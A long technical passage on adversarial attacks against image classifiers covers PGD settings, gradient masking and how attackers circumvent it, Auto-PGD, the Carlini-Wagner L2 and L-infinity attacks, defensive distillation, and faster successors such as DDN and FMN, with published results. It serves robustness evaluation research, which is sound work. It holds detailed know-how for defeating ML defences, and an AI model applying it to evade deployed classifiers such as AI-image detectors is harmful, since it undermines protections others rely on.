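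From this they conjectured that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary: no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find much higher maxima. They conceded that isolated higher maxima might exist, but thought these would be hard to find with gradient methods. If the conjecture is right, a network that withstands PGD should withstand other gradient attacks.

Their CIFAR-10 results fitted the idea. They trained the same wide residual network in three ways and attacked each version with ε = 8/255 and steps of 2/255. The figures are accuracies from 2017.

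| Training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples, 7 steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM examples classified those examples more accurately than clean images but failed completely against PGD. It had overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces. The PGD-trained network kept 45.8% accuracy against PGD, which the paper rounds to 46% in its headline figure. Its accuracy was 46.8% against thirty steps of PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss, so changing the loss did not make the attack stronger on this network.

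### How the settings interact

A pixel value can change by at most α times the number of steps, and this product must exceed ε for the attack to reach the edge of the box from the clean image. With a random start, a value may begin at one end of its interval and need to move 2ε to reach the other. *The Shape of Events* (2026) follows a common rule that sets α to 2.5ε divided by the number of steps, or ε/4 for ten steps. The maximum total change is then 2.5ε, which is enough to cross the whole box.

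*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) shows that PGD can be weaker than FGSM when its steps are too small. In its experiments on tabular cybersecurity data, PGD took ten steps with a step size α of 0.01, and the largest budget ε was 0.1. At that budget, a value could reach the edge only if its gradient kept the same sign at every step. Of the five step sizes tested, 0.01 produced the weakest attack, and PGD overtook FGSM once α reached 0.05. The paper still recommends setting α to ε divided by the number of steps, which gives the same 0.01 at the largest budget.

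A large α causes a different problem, because PGD can step over an adversarial example repeatedly without landing on it. Suppose a margin depends on the changes to two pixel values as m = 0.49 − 5δ₁ + 100(δ₂ − 0.02)², with ε = 0.1. An adversarial example exists at (0.1, 0.02), where the margin is −0.01. Starting from zero with α = 0.05, PGD reaches (0.1, 0) at the second step and then alternates between that point and (0.1, 0.05) forever. The margins there are 0.03 and 0.08, both positive, so the label never changes. With α = 0.025, the attack succeeds at the fifth step. With a step of 2ε, every value with a non-zero gradient lands on a face of the box, so PGD tests mostly corners.

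*RAID* (2025) tested three PGD step sizes at two budgets on detectors of AI-generated images, using ten steps and perturbations computed on other detectors. At ε = 8/255, a step size of α = 0.01 reduced the detectors' AUROC, a measure of how well they separate real from generated images, by 64.8%. Step sizes of 0.03 and 0.05 reduced it by 57.6% and 40.1%. At ε = 16/255, 0.03 worked best. The best step size was about a third of the smaller budget and half of the larger one, so copying a step size from a paper with a different budget can weaken the attack.

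Cycles like the one in the example are common in real networks. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) ran PGD on twelve defended models, starting from the clean image and taking up to 1,000 steps of size ε/4. With a fixed step size and no randomness, an attack that returns to an earlier perturbation must repeat itself, so they stopped each run at the first repeat. This left robust accuracy unchanged and reduced the number of steps by more than 40%, and by as much as 96%, on ten of the models. On the other two, both trained for CIFAR-100, the reduction was less than 2%.

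When PGD succeeds on an image, it usually does so within a few steps. Among the successes, the median number of steps was three for eleven of the twelve models and two for the other. It was also three for an undefended ImageNet network at ε = 4/255. Three widely used attack libraries still run every requested step because they do not check for success along the way. With a setting such as Souri and colleagues' 100 steps of 0.01, most steps on an undefended victim model therefore raise the loss of images that are already misclassified.

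*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) suggests testing whether an attack has had enough steps by doubling the number and checking whether the result improves. According to the paper, attacks with ε = 8/255 and a step size of 1/255 should converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations. The test can't detect a poor step size, because an attack that cycles between the same points also stops improving.

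Extra steps and restarts strengthen PGD to varying degrees. On the digit network of Mądry and colleagues, going from 40 to 100 steps lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 91.8%, and twenty restarts lowered it further to 89.3%. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), 100 steps without restarts lowered accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluation with 1,000 restarts measured 52.9% accuracy on a sample of 1,000 images. Model rankings seem less sensitive to restarts than accuracies are. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) ranked 20 image encoders using ten-step PGD, and the rankings with one and five restarts had a correlation above 0.97.

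### Gradient masking

The universality conjecture assumes that the attacker has useful gradients. A defence causes gradient masking if it removes them, whether or not adversarial examples remain nearby. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the budgets that the defences were claimed to withstand.

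They identified three mechanisms, each with its own remedy:

- Some defences include an operation with no usable derivative, such as a filter that cleans the image first. The attacker runs the filter as normal but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. If the filter barely changes the image, the approximation can be no filter at all.
- Others add randomness, so one gradient is a poor guide to the average behaviour. The attacker averages gradients over many random draws.
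- Others feed the image through a long optimisation loop, which makes gradients vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in new variables that avoid differentiating through the loop.

A defense may be masking gradients if one-step attacks beat iterative ones, attacks without gradients beat attacks with them, random sampling finds adversarial examples that PGD missed, or accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited perturbation budget. One-step attacks can also beat iterative ones because of a bad step size, as happened in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*. Athalye and colleagues found no sign of masking in the adversarial training defense by Mądry's team, and their attacks left its CIFAR-10 accuracy at 47%.

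When a defence only partly masks gradients, PGD's settings determine whether it appears robust. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested defences that add a penalty on the logits during training. They ran PGD with its usual settings, then with more and larger steps, and then added restarts. The perturbation budget was 76.5/255 for digits and 16/255 for the other two datasets.

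| Dataset and defence | Usual settings | More and larger steps | With restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Digits, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The attacks on digits used 10,000 restarts, and the others used 100. The Tiny ImageNet figures come from targeted attacks with random target classes, so they are not directly comparable with the rest. With the usual settings, an attack could move a total of only 1.25 to 1.33 times ε, which is too short to cross the box of allowed perturbations from a bad starting point.

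Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the final loss over 10,000 restarts for individual digits, as Mądry and colleagues had done in 2017. On a network with one of the logit penalties, only a few starting points for some digits led to a loss high enough to guarantee a wrong label. The 2017 experiments had failed to find such isolated maxima. The tight clustering of losses seen in those experiments therefore does not hold for all networks.

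### Confident networks and Auto-PGD

A network can also defeat PGD by being very confident. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇L = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i

As p_y approaches 1, every coefficient in the gradient approaches zero. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient still produces a full step, but a gradient rounded to exactly zero produces no step. Multiplying the toy classifier's logits by 1,000 changes none of its labels but raises the margin from 1 to 1,000. The wrong class's probability is then e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point.

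Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a loss that ignores the scale of the logits. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) is

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

For logits of 5, 4 and 3, with the first class correct, the DLR loss is −(5 − 4)/(5 − 3) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by ten leaves it at −0.5, while the cross-entropy loss falls from 0.41 to 0.00005. The DLR loss is positive only when the predicted label is wrong. The margin alone, which PGD can also use as a loss, avoids the vanishing coefficients in the cross-entropy gradient but still changes with the scale of the logits.

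Croce and Hein's other change, Auto-PGD (APGD), removes the choice of step size, so the user chooses only the number of steps. It begins with steps of 2ε to explore the box, and adds momentum by mixing a quarter of the previous move into each new one. It checks its progress at fixed points, which for a run of 100 steps fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size did not change at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point found so far.

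The table compares these changes on three CIFAR-10 networks with budgets of about 8/255. One network is a public model from Mądry's team, and the other two use different defences published in 2019. Each figure is robust accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Mądry's model | ResNet-18 defence | Wide ResNet defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy, α = ε/10 | 44.93% | 78.94% | 69.63% |
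| PGD, cross-entropy, α = ε/4 | 44.83% | 78.94% | 69.10% |
| PGD, cross-entropy, α = 2ε | 46.46% | 78.94% | 61.03% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 44.56% | 78.94% | 67.77% |
| PGD, DLR, α = ε/4 | 46.30% | 51.99% | 49.01% |
| PGD, DLR, α = 2ε | 48.13% | 44.62% | 35.15% |
| APGD, DLR targeted at each wrong class | 44.28% | 41.16% | 29.73% |

On Mądry's model, all the attacks give results within four percentage points of one another. The 2017 conjecture holds up well there, since even AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of four attacks, only lowers the reported accuracy from 47.04% to 44.04%. On the ResNet-18, no step size helps PGD unless the loss function is changed, because the cross-entropy gradient is almost entirely zero. The Wide ResNet is vulnerable to PGD with very large steps, which Croce and Hein attribute to masked gradients. With steps that large, PGD behaves more like a random search.

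Across 43 networks, the best fixed-step version of PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.84% with the cross-entropy loss and 50.47% with the DLR loss. APGD reduced it to 54.00% and 48.53%, so changing the loss mattered more on average than adapting the step size. Changing the loss can also save a lot of computation. Nine targeted APGD runs lowered the accuracy of the model from *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* to 54.94% on the full test set, with about a hundredth as many steps as the 1,000 restarts.

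These weaknesses had led published papers to overstate robustness. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended models, it found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the Wide ResNet defence in the table, robust accuracy fell from the reported 66.9% to 26.93%. Not every original evaluation used plain PGD, so the gaps reflect poor evaluation in general. For the Wide ResNet, though, targeted APGD alone accounts for nearly all of the drop.

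The gap is much smaller for well-tested defences. Doldo and colleagues' fixed-step PGD results were within 3 points of the published figures from stronger attacks on CIFAR-10, within 7 on CIFAR-100, and within 1 on all but one of their ImageNet models.

Doldo and colleagues argue that plain PGD is often stronger than APGD. On four of their seven CIFAR models, PGD left accuracies 7 to 11 points lower than APGD did, and on the other three the attacks were within about 1.3 points. One of the large gaps is on a Wide ResNet that Croce and Hein also tested with cross-entropy at 8/255. The two teams report similar accuracies under PGD, 62.02% for Doldo and colleagues and 61.86% for Croce and Hein. Under APGD, Doldo and colleagues report 69.35%, while Croce and Hein found 61.47% with the same number of steps and restarts. This gap seems more likely to come from a difference in how the two teams ran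 APGD than from a real weakness in the method, and the same difference may explain the other large gaps. Scionis and colleagues still count APGD among the best L-infinity attacks in 2026. They have adapted it to the minimum-norm problem by letting ε change for each image during the run.

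## The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack

Like DeepFool, the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack searches for the smallest L2 perturbation that makes a classifier mislabel an image. It adds the size of the perturbation to a term for misclassification, and a general-purpose optimiser reduces the sum over thousands of steps, which makes the attack far slower than DeepFool or PGD. Two years after Carlini and Wagner published it, Rony and colleagues still described it as the most effective white-box L2 attack in the literature.

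### Replacing the constraint with a penalty

Carlini and Wagner start from the minimum-norm problem with a chosen target class t. An optimiser cannot work with the condition on the label directly, because the label jumps from one class to another and has no useful gradient. They therefore choose a function f that is zero or negative when the network predicts t and positive otherwise, and add it to the squared distance:

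minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ) over δ, subject to every value of x + δ lying in [0, 1]

The trade-off constant c sets the weight of misclassification against distance. Szegedy and colleagues had used a sum of the same kind, with cross-entropy as the second term. Carlini and Wagner use a difference between logits:

f(x′) = max((highest logit other than z_t) − z_t, −κ)

If the logits are 5, 4 and 3 and t is the third class, then f is 5 − 3 = 2, and it falls as the attack raises the third logit or lowers the first. With the confidence κ set to 0, f stops falling at zero, when the target's logit equals the largest of the others. After that, only the distance term affects the optimization, and it moves the image back towards the clean one. With κ = 1, f keeps falling until the target's logit is 1 higher than any other. A larger κ makes the misclassification more confident but leaves the image further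 from the clean one.

All of Carlini and Wagner's own attacks were targeted. For untargeted attacks, Rony and colleagues give

f(x′) = max(z_y − (highest other logit), −κ)

where y is the correct class. This is the margin, with a floor at −κ.

### What c and κ do on the toy classifier

The toy classifier's margin is 1 at the clean point and falls by 5 per unit of distance in the steepest direction. After a move of length d in that direction, the untargeted sum is

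d² + c · max(1 − 5d, −κ)

Until f reaches its floor, the slope of the sum is 2d − 5c, so the minimum is at d = 2.5c. After that floor, moving further only adds distance.

| κ | c | Distance | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.5 | correct label |
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0 | on the boundary |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | on the boundary |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.3 | −0.5 | wrong label, confidence not reached |
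| 1 | 0.16 | 0.4 | −1 | wrong label, confidence reached |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | −1 | wrong label, confidence reached |

With κ = 0, the attack fails for any c below 0.08. At 0.08 and above, it finds a point at distance 0.2, the true minimum. Setting κ to 1 doubles the distance to 0.4 and raises the smallest sufficient c to 0.16. The two classes tie at the boundary, but in practice the optimiser steps back and forth across it, and the attack keeps the closest misclassified point it finds.

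For any linear classifier with margin m and weights w, the smallest c that reaches the requested confidence is 2(m + κ)/‖w‖₂². The effects of c and κ therefore depend on the scale of the logits, so the same κ can have very different effects on two networks. If the toy classifier's logits were 100 times larger, its labels would stay the same, but the smallest c for κ = 0 would drop from 0.08 to 0.0008. Setting κ to 1 would then lengthen the perturbation by 1% instead of doubling it.

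### Valid pixels and the optimiser

To keep pixel values valid, Carlini and Wagner write each one as a function of a new variable:

x′ᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, x′ᵢ lies between 0 and 1 for any wᵢ, so the optimiser can change w freely. The perturbation is δᵢ = x′ᵢ − xᵢ.

They compared this with two kinds of clipping. One clips the image after every step, which can disrupt an optimiser whose updates depend on earlier steps, because clipping changes where those steps left the image. The other clips only the values passed to f, not the variables themselves. A variable that has moved well outside the valid range then has no effect on f, so its gradient is zero even when moving it back would help.

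The tanh substitution makes very dark and very bright pixels less sensitive to changes in w. The derivative of x′ᵢ with respect to wᵢ is 2x′ᵢ(1 − x′ᵢ), which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel and about 0.04 for a pixel value of 0.02, so the same small change in w moves the mid-grey pixel about 13 times as far. A pixel value of exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite w, so Carlini and Wagner use a factor slightly larger than ½.

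The attack uses Adam, a form of gradient descent that is also common in training networks. Adam keeps a running average of past gradients and divides it by a running estimate of their size. Its first step changes each wᵢ by about the learning rate, whatever the gradient's size. With a learning rate of 0.01, that step moves a mid-grey value by about 0.005, or 1.3/255. The learning rate therefore plays a role similar to PGD's step size. If it is too low for the number of iterations, the image may never reach the boundary, and if it is too high, the image jumps around near the boundary without settling close to it. Carlini and Wagner also tried plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum, which gave equally good results but converged much more slowly.

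### Searching for c

Carlini and Wagner tested how c affects the attack on real networks by running it on handwritten digits with values of c from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. It always succeeded when c was above 1, but the perturbations were larger.

A large c does no such harm on the toy classifier, because its sum has the same minimum for every c above 0.08. On a real network, the optimiser may not find the best minimum. When c is large, the first steps reduce f as fast as possible, with almost no weight on distance, which can move the image to a distant part of the boundary, where it stays.

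The attack therefore uses a modified binary search to look for the smallest c that works, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. On the toy classifier, a search that starts at 0.01 and multiplies c by ten until the first success would fail at 0.01 and succeed at 0.1. Repeatedly halving the interval would then test 0.055 and 0.0775, which fail, and 0.08875, which succeeds. Using the smallest successful c is only a rule of thumb. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, it gave a distance within 5% of the best c's distance in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

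A single value of c would not suit a whole dataset. Rony and colleagues recorded the best c for each digit image and found values from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a ratio of about 65,000. The attack often needed larger values against networks trained on adversarial examples. This may be because, in the formula for linear classifiers, the smallest c rises with the distance to the boundary and falls as the gradient gets steeper. Souri and colleagues set c to 100 or 1,000, well above the range that Rony and colleagues found.

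The optimiser can get stuck in a poor local minimum even with the search over c. Carlini and Wagner therefore also start it from several random points in a ball around the clean image. The ball's radius is the distance from the clean image to the closest adversarial example found so far.

### Seven loss functions

Carlini and Wagner chose f by experiment. They tested seven candidate functions with each of the three ways of handling pixel limits, using 1,000 random instances for every combination. Each attack used 20 search steps over c, with 10,000 Adam iterations per step. They found the same ranking of functions on digits and CIFAR-10 but reported only the digit results.

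The table gives mean L2 distances over successful attacks only, with target classes chosen at random. Success rates below 100% are in brackets. A "gap" is the highest value among the other classes minus the target class's value. Softplus, log(1 + eᵘ), is a smooth version of max(u, 0).

| Function f | tanh | Clipping inside f | Clipping after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy for the target | 4.35 | 5.21 | 4.11 |
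| Gap in probability | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| Softplus of the gap in probability | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| Shortfall of the target's probability from 0.5 | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 4.20 | 3.47 |
| Gap in logits (the final choice) | 3.47 | 4.11 | 3.41 |
| Softplus of the gap in logits | 3.53 | 4.14 | 3.43 |

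Carlini and Wagner report a threefold difference in quality between the best function and the worst. They name cross-entropy, the usual choice in earlier work, as the worst, but in their table the three functions that depend directly on probabilities did much worse. With tanh, those three failed on about half of the instances, and their average distances are short but cover only their successes. Cross-entropy succeeded on every instance, with perturbations about 25% longer than those from the gap in logits.

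The results also show that the tanh substitution matters less than the choice of f. When f was the gap in logits, clipping after each step gave slightly smaller perturbations than tanh did.

Carlini and Wagner attribute the differences between functions to the gradient of f. A fixed c has to balance f against distance for the whole run. If f is almost flat at the clean image, the image moves only if c is huge. Near the boundary, where f is much steeper, the same c makes the distance term negligible. They measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ for cross-entropy around the clean image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, a ratio of about half a million. For the function based on the target's shortfall from 0.5, the average c that the search found was 10⁶.

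This explanation works well for the cross-entropy of the correct class, which an untargeted attack tries to raise. The gradient of that loss contains the factor 1 − p_y, which also stalls PGD on very confident networks. With two classes, this factor is less than a millionth at a margin of 14 and ½ on the boundary, while the corresponding factor for the logit difference is 1 in both places. In *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?*, Li, Wang and Wu (2020) measured the cross-entropy gradient for the predicted label on digits and CIFAR-10. It was tiny at clean images and much larger at L2 adversarial examples, which lie close to the boundary, and they built a detector based on this difference. They found no such separation for adversarial examples from L-infinity attacks, and attributed this to those images usually lying far from the boundary.

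The explanation fits the targeted attacks in the table less well. The cross-entropy for the target class has a slope of one minus the target's probability, which is close to 1 at the clean image and still ½ on a two-class boundary. A single c can work despite a factor-of-two change in slope. With two classes, the softplus of the gap in logits equals the target's cross-entropy minus a constant, and it was among the best functions tested. The cause of cross-entropy's 25% disadvantage is therefore unclear. The printed formulas don't explain it, because the one for cross-entropy has the wrong sign and the one for the logarithm of the probability is undefined for every possible probability.

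### Cost and distances on CIFAR-10

Twenty search steps of 10,000 iterations each add up to 200,000 iterations per image. Carlini and Wagner found that in 92% of cases Adam came within 95% of the optimum in the first 1,000 iterations of a step, but they ran all 10,000 for completeness. They reported that the attack was 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 attacks.

Rony and colleagues later ran the attack with nine search steps, a starting c of 0.01 and early stopping. On CIFAR-10, it still needed about 36,000 gradient computations per image and took half an hour for 1,000 images. On ImageNet, 1,000 images took more than 35 hours.

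They also tested the attack with only 100 iterations, after tuning the learning rate and c for each dataset. Untargeted attacks with a single fixed c still succeeded on at least 99.4% of images. For the hardest target class, the success rate was 95.8% on CIFAR-10, 66.2% on ImageNet and 31.7% on digits. Splitting the 100 iterations among four values of c raised these rates to 98.7%, 80.6% and 69.9%, but also made the perturbations larger. A low success rate in a short run can therefore be due more to the attack's settings than to the network's robustness.

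In the original CIFAR-10 experiments, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image. The mean L2 distance was 0.17 for the easiest target class, 0.33 for a random one and 0.51 for the hardest. A distance of 0.33 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by about 1.5/255. The mean for the easiest class makes the attack look slightly better than it is, because the network was only 80% accurate and an image it already mislabels needs no change.

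Carlini and Wagner's implementation of DeepFool had an average distance of 0.85 on the same network, five times that of their attack. Rony and colleagues found only a small gap between the two attacks when they used a public implementation of DeepFool on the same architecture. Much of the original difference therefore probably came from Carlini and Wagner's implementation of DeepFool.

### Defensive distillation

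Carlini and Wagner developed the attack to test defensive distillation, a defence that Nicolas Papernot and colleagues had proposed. The defence had reportedly cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

Defensive distillation trains two networks with the same architecture. The first learns from the ordinary labels, with its logits divided by a temperature T before the softmax. The second learns to reproduce the first network's output probabilities, also at temperature T. The second network is then used with T set to 1.

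Training makes the network's logits about T times larger, which offsets the division. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured this effect on digits and found that the sum of the absolute logits averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on one distilled at T = 100. Logits that large make many cross-entropy gradients round to zero, so distillation was an early case of gradient masking.

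Their first successful attack on the defence slightly modified an existing method that makes a few pixels fully black or fully white. They divided the logits by T before the softmax, which restored the gradients, and made two other minor adjustments. The attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of digits by changing 36 pixels on average. The same attack succeeded only 86% of the time against an ordinary network.

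The L2 attack needs no such repair, because f depends on the logits and the search over c adapts to their scale. It succeeded on every image at T = 100. When Carlini and Wagner varied T from 1 to 100 on digits, the mean distance was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05).

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value and that the L2 attack did only slightly worse against it. That is a fair description of the digit results, where the mean distance for a random target rose from 1.76 to 2.2. On CIFAR-10, distillation nearly doubled the distance, from 0.33 to 0.60. Even so, a distance of 0.60 spread evenly over the image is less than 3/255 per pixel value, and the claim that attacks almost always failed against distillation was wrong.

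Carlini and Wagner's second way around the defence also used κ. They made adversarial examples on an undefended network and tested whether these also fooled a different one. Between two ordinary digit networks, each trained on half the data, the share that transferred rose steadily as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. Transfer to a distilled network reached 100% only at κ = 40. They recommend this test for any defence that blocks gradients, since the attacker never needs the defended network's gradients.

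### Faster successors

The search over c accounts for much of the attack's cost, and later L2 attacks remove it. Rony and colleagues replaced the penalty with a distance that the attack adjusts directly. In their attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), each iteration has four parts:

1. Take a step that raises the cross-entropy loss, along the gradient scaled to a fixed length.
2. Reduce the allowed distance ε by 5% if the current image is already adversarial, or increase it by 5% if not.
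3. Rescale the whole perturbation to length ε.
4. Clip the pixel values to the valid range.

The attack uses only the gradient's direction, so changes in the size of the cross-entropy gradient don't matter unless it rounds to zero. On the toy classifier, with a starting ε of 1, the distance falls to about 0.203 in roughly 33 iterations, and the perturbed point then alternates between the two sides of the boundary. A 5% decrease followed by a 5% increase leaves ε 0.25% smaller, so the successful distances slowly approach 0.2.

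The table gives mean L2 distances from Rony and colleagues' untargeted attacks, with the average number of gradient computations per image in brackets.

| Attack | Digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 10,000 iterations | 1.40 (54,007) | 0.154 (36,009) | 0.47 (21,309) |
| Carlini-Wagner, 100 iterations, fixed c | 1.59 (100) | 0.173 (91) | 0.99 (48) |
| DDN, 100 iterations | 1.46 (100) | 0.150 (100) | 0.38 (100) |
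| DDN, 1,000 iterations | 1.42 (1,000) | 0.148 (1,000) | 0.36 (1,000) |

DDN's main advantage is speed. On ImageNet, 100 iterations of DDN took less than ten minutes for 1,000 images, compared with more than 35 hours for the full Carlini-Wagner attack. The distances are similar on the two smaller datasets, and neither attack always gives the smaller one. On an undefended Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10, the mean distance was 0.134 for the full Carlini-Wagner attack and 0.143 for DDN.

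*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to other norms. Its attack, FMN, returns to the logit difference as the loss. Until FMN finds its first adversarial example, it sets ε with the same linear estimate of the distance to the boundary that DeepFool uses. After that, it shrinks or enlarges ε by a percentage that decreases over the run. It also lets the perturbation be shorter than ε, whereas DDN always rescales it to length ε.

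A comparison with DDN and FMN shows how much the Carlini-Wagner attack depends on its settings. The attack ran with nine search steps of 250 iterations and several values of c and the learning rate. On the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's team, with one configuration for all images, the median distance was 0.86 for Carlini-Wagner, 0.66 for DDN and 0.67 for FMN. With the best configuration for each image, the medians were 0.67, 0.64 and 0.61, so Carlini-Wagner came close to the other two but needed many runs per image.

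On the same team's digit network, Carlini-Wagner's median distance was 4.22 even with the best configuration for each image, compared with 1.71 for DDN and 1.23 for FMN. Rony and colleagues had allowed 10,000 iterations per search step on what was probably the same network, and got a median of 2.11 for Carlini-Wagner. The team's shorter runs seem to have doubled the estimated distance.

*HO-FMN* (2024) automates the choice of FMN's settings. More recently, Scionis and colleagues combined several minimum-norm attacks by dividing a fixed number of queries among the attacks that add most to the combined result. They count each forward or backward pass through the network as one query. They tested the combinations on 13 defended CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models that they had not used to build them. With 4,000 queries per image, the L2 combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 models,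 although AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries.

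## The Carlini-Wagner L-infinity attack and its two forms

Two different algorithms are called the "Carlini-Wagner L-infinity attack". The original, which Carlini and Wagner published alongside their L2 attack, is a minimum-norm attack that searches for the perturbation with the smallest L-infinity norm. The other is a fixed-budget attack that takes ε as an input and runs PGD with Carlini and Wagner's margin loss in place of cross-entropy. The two algorithms need different settings and produce different images.

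### Why gradient descent fails on the L-infinity norm

The obvious way to build the attack is to put the L-infinity norm into the sum from the L2 attack:

minimise ‖δ‖∞ + c · f(x + δ)

Carlini and Wagner tried this and got very poor results. The norm depends only on the largest change, so its gradient is zero for every other pixel value. Suppose the attack has changed one value by 0.50 and another by 0.49. The norm term reduces only the first change, while the f term may still increase the second. After one step the changes could be 0.49 and 0.50, and the norm term would then reduce only the second. The optimiser can alternate like this forever without reducing the largest change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and at each step the norm term usually limits the change to only one of them.

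### The τ penalty

Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with a penalty on every change larger than a limit τ:

minimise Σ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0) + c · f(x + δ)

With τ = 0.45, the changes of 0.50 and 0.49 both exceed τ, and the penalty pushes both down equally strongly. Changes smaller than τ add no penalty. The formula in the 2016 paper lacks the absolute value signs, so it would not penalise large negative changes. *attack_cw.py*, a public implementation based on the attack library Foolbox, includes them.

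The full search works as follows:

1. Set τ to 1 and c to a very low value.
2. Minimise the sum by gradient descent. If the image does not get the wrong label, double c and try again, giving up once c passes a fixed ceiling.
3. If every change is below τ, multiply τ by 0.9 and return to step 2, starting from the image just found.
4. Otherwise, stop and keep the last adversarial image that stayed within its limit.

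In the first round, the penalty is always zero because no value on a 0–1 scale can change by more than 1. Any adversarial example is therefore accepted in that round, however far it is from the original image. The limit is tightened in later rounds.

*attack_cw.py* also stops once τ falls to 1/256, about one pixel-value step in an 8-bit image. Reaching that value from τ = 1 takes up to 53 rounds of up to 1,000 iterations each, and the code repeats the process for five values of c. It often needs fewer rounds because it lowers τ to the largest change in the current image before multiplying τ by 0.9.

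On the toy classifier, the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary lowers each feature by 0.143. After 18 reductions, τ is 0.150, and the attack can still cross the boundary without a penalty. After one more, τ is 0.135, and lowering both features by that much leaves a margin of 0.054. What happens next depends on c:

- If c is below 0.25, moving further would add more to the penalty than it takes off the other term, so the label stays correct.
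- If c is above 0.25, the attack lowers x₂ by 0.149, which reaches the boundary but exceeds the limit.

In both cases, the search ends with a perturbation whose L-infinity norm is between 0.143 and 0.150. On any linear classifier, the last successful τ is at most 11% above the true minimum if the optimiser solves every round. A factor closer to 1 would give a more accurate result but take more rounds.

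### Reported distances

The table gives Carlini and Wagner's mean L-infinity distances on CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Success rates below 100% are in brackets. Iterative gradient sign is PGD without the random start. For that attack and FGSM, Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest ε that worked on each image.

| Attack | Easiest target class | Random target class | Hardest target class |
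|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner L-infinity | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| Iterative gradient sign | 0.0078 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| FGSM | 0.015 (99%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.34 (1%) |

The Carlini-Wagner distances are about 2.3, 3.3 and 4.8 steps out of 255, well below the common budget of 8/255. The improvement over iterative gradient sign is small, and the older attack did better for the easiest class and was about ten times faster. Carlini and Wagner describe their L-infinity results as comparable in quality to earlier work, with a higher success rate.

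At distances this small, rounding to 8-bit pixel values can undo an attack. Carlini and Wagner rounded every image and, where necessary, repaired it by changing one pixel value at a time. This repair never failed, and their success rates account for the rounding.

Two of Carlini and Wagner's claims about the attack are stronger than their results support. They report that on ImageNet it can produce any desired label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value, a change of at most 0.004. Their mean distance was 0.004 for untargeted attacks, but 0.006 for a random target and 0.01 for the least likely one. They also report that the attack works about as well against defensive distillation as without it. For a random target, distillation raised the mean distance only from 0.16 to 0.18 on digits, but from 0.013 to 0.023 on CIFAR-10.

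### PGD with the margin loss

The fixed-budget attack has no τ and no search over c. It takes signed steps that lower f = max(margin, −κ), and clips the image to the box of radius ε after each step, as PGD does:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ − α · sign(∇f(xₜ)))

Mądry and colleagues used this attack for the rows labelled "CW" in their results, and "CW+" for the same attack with κ = 50.

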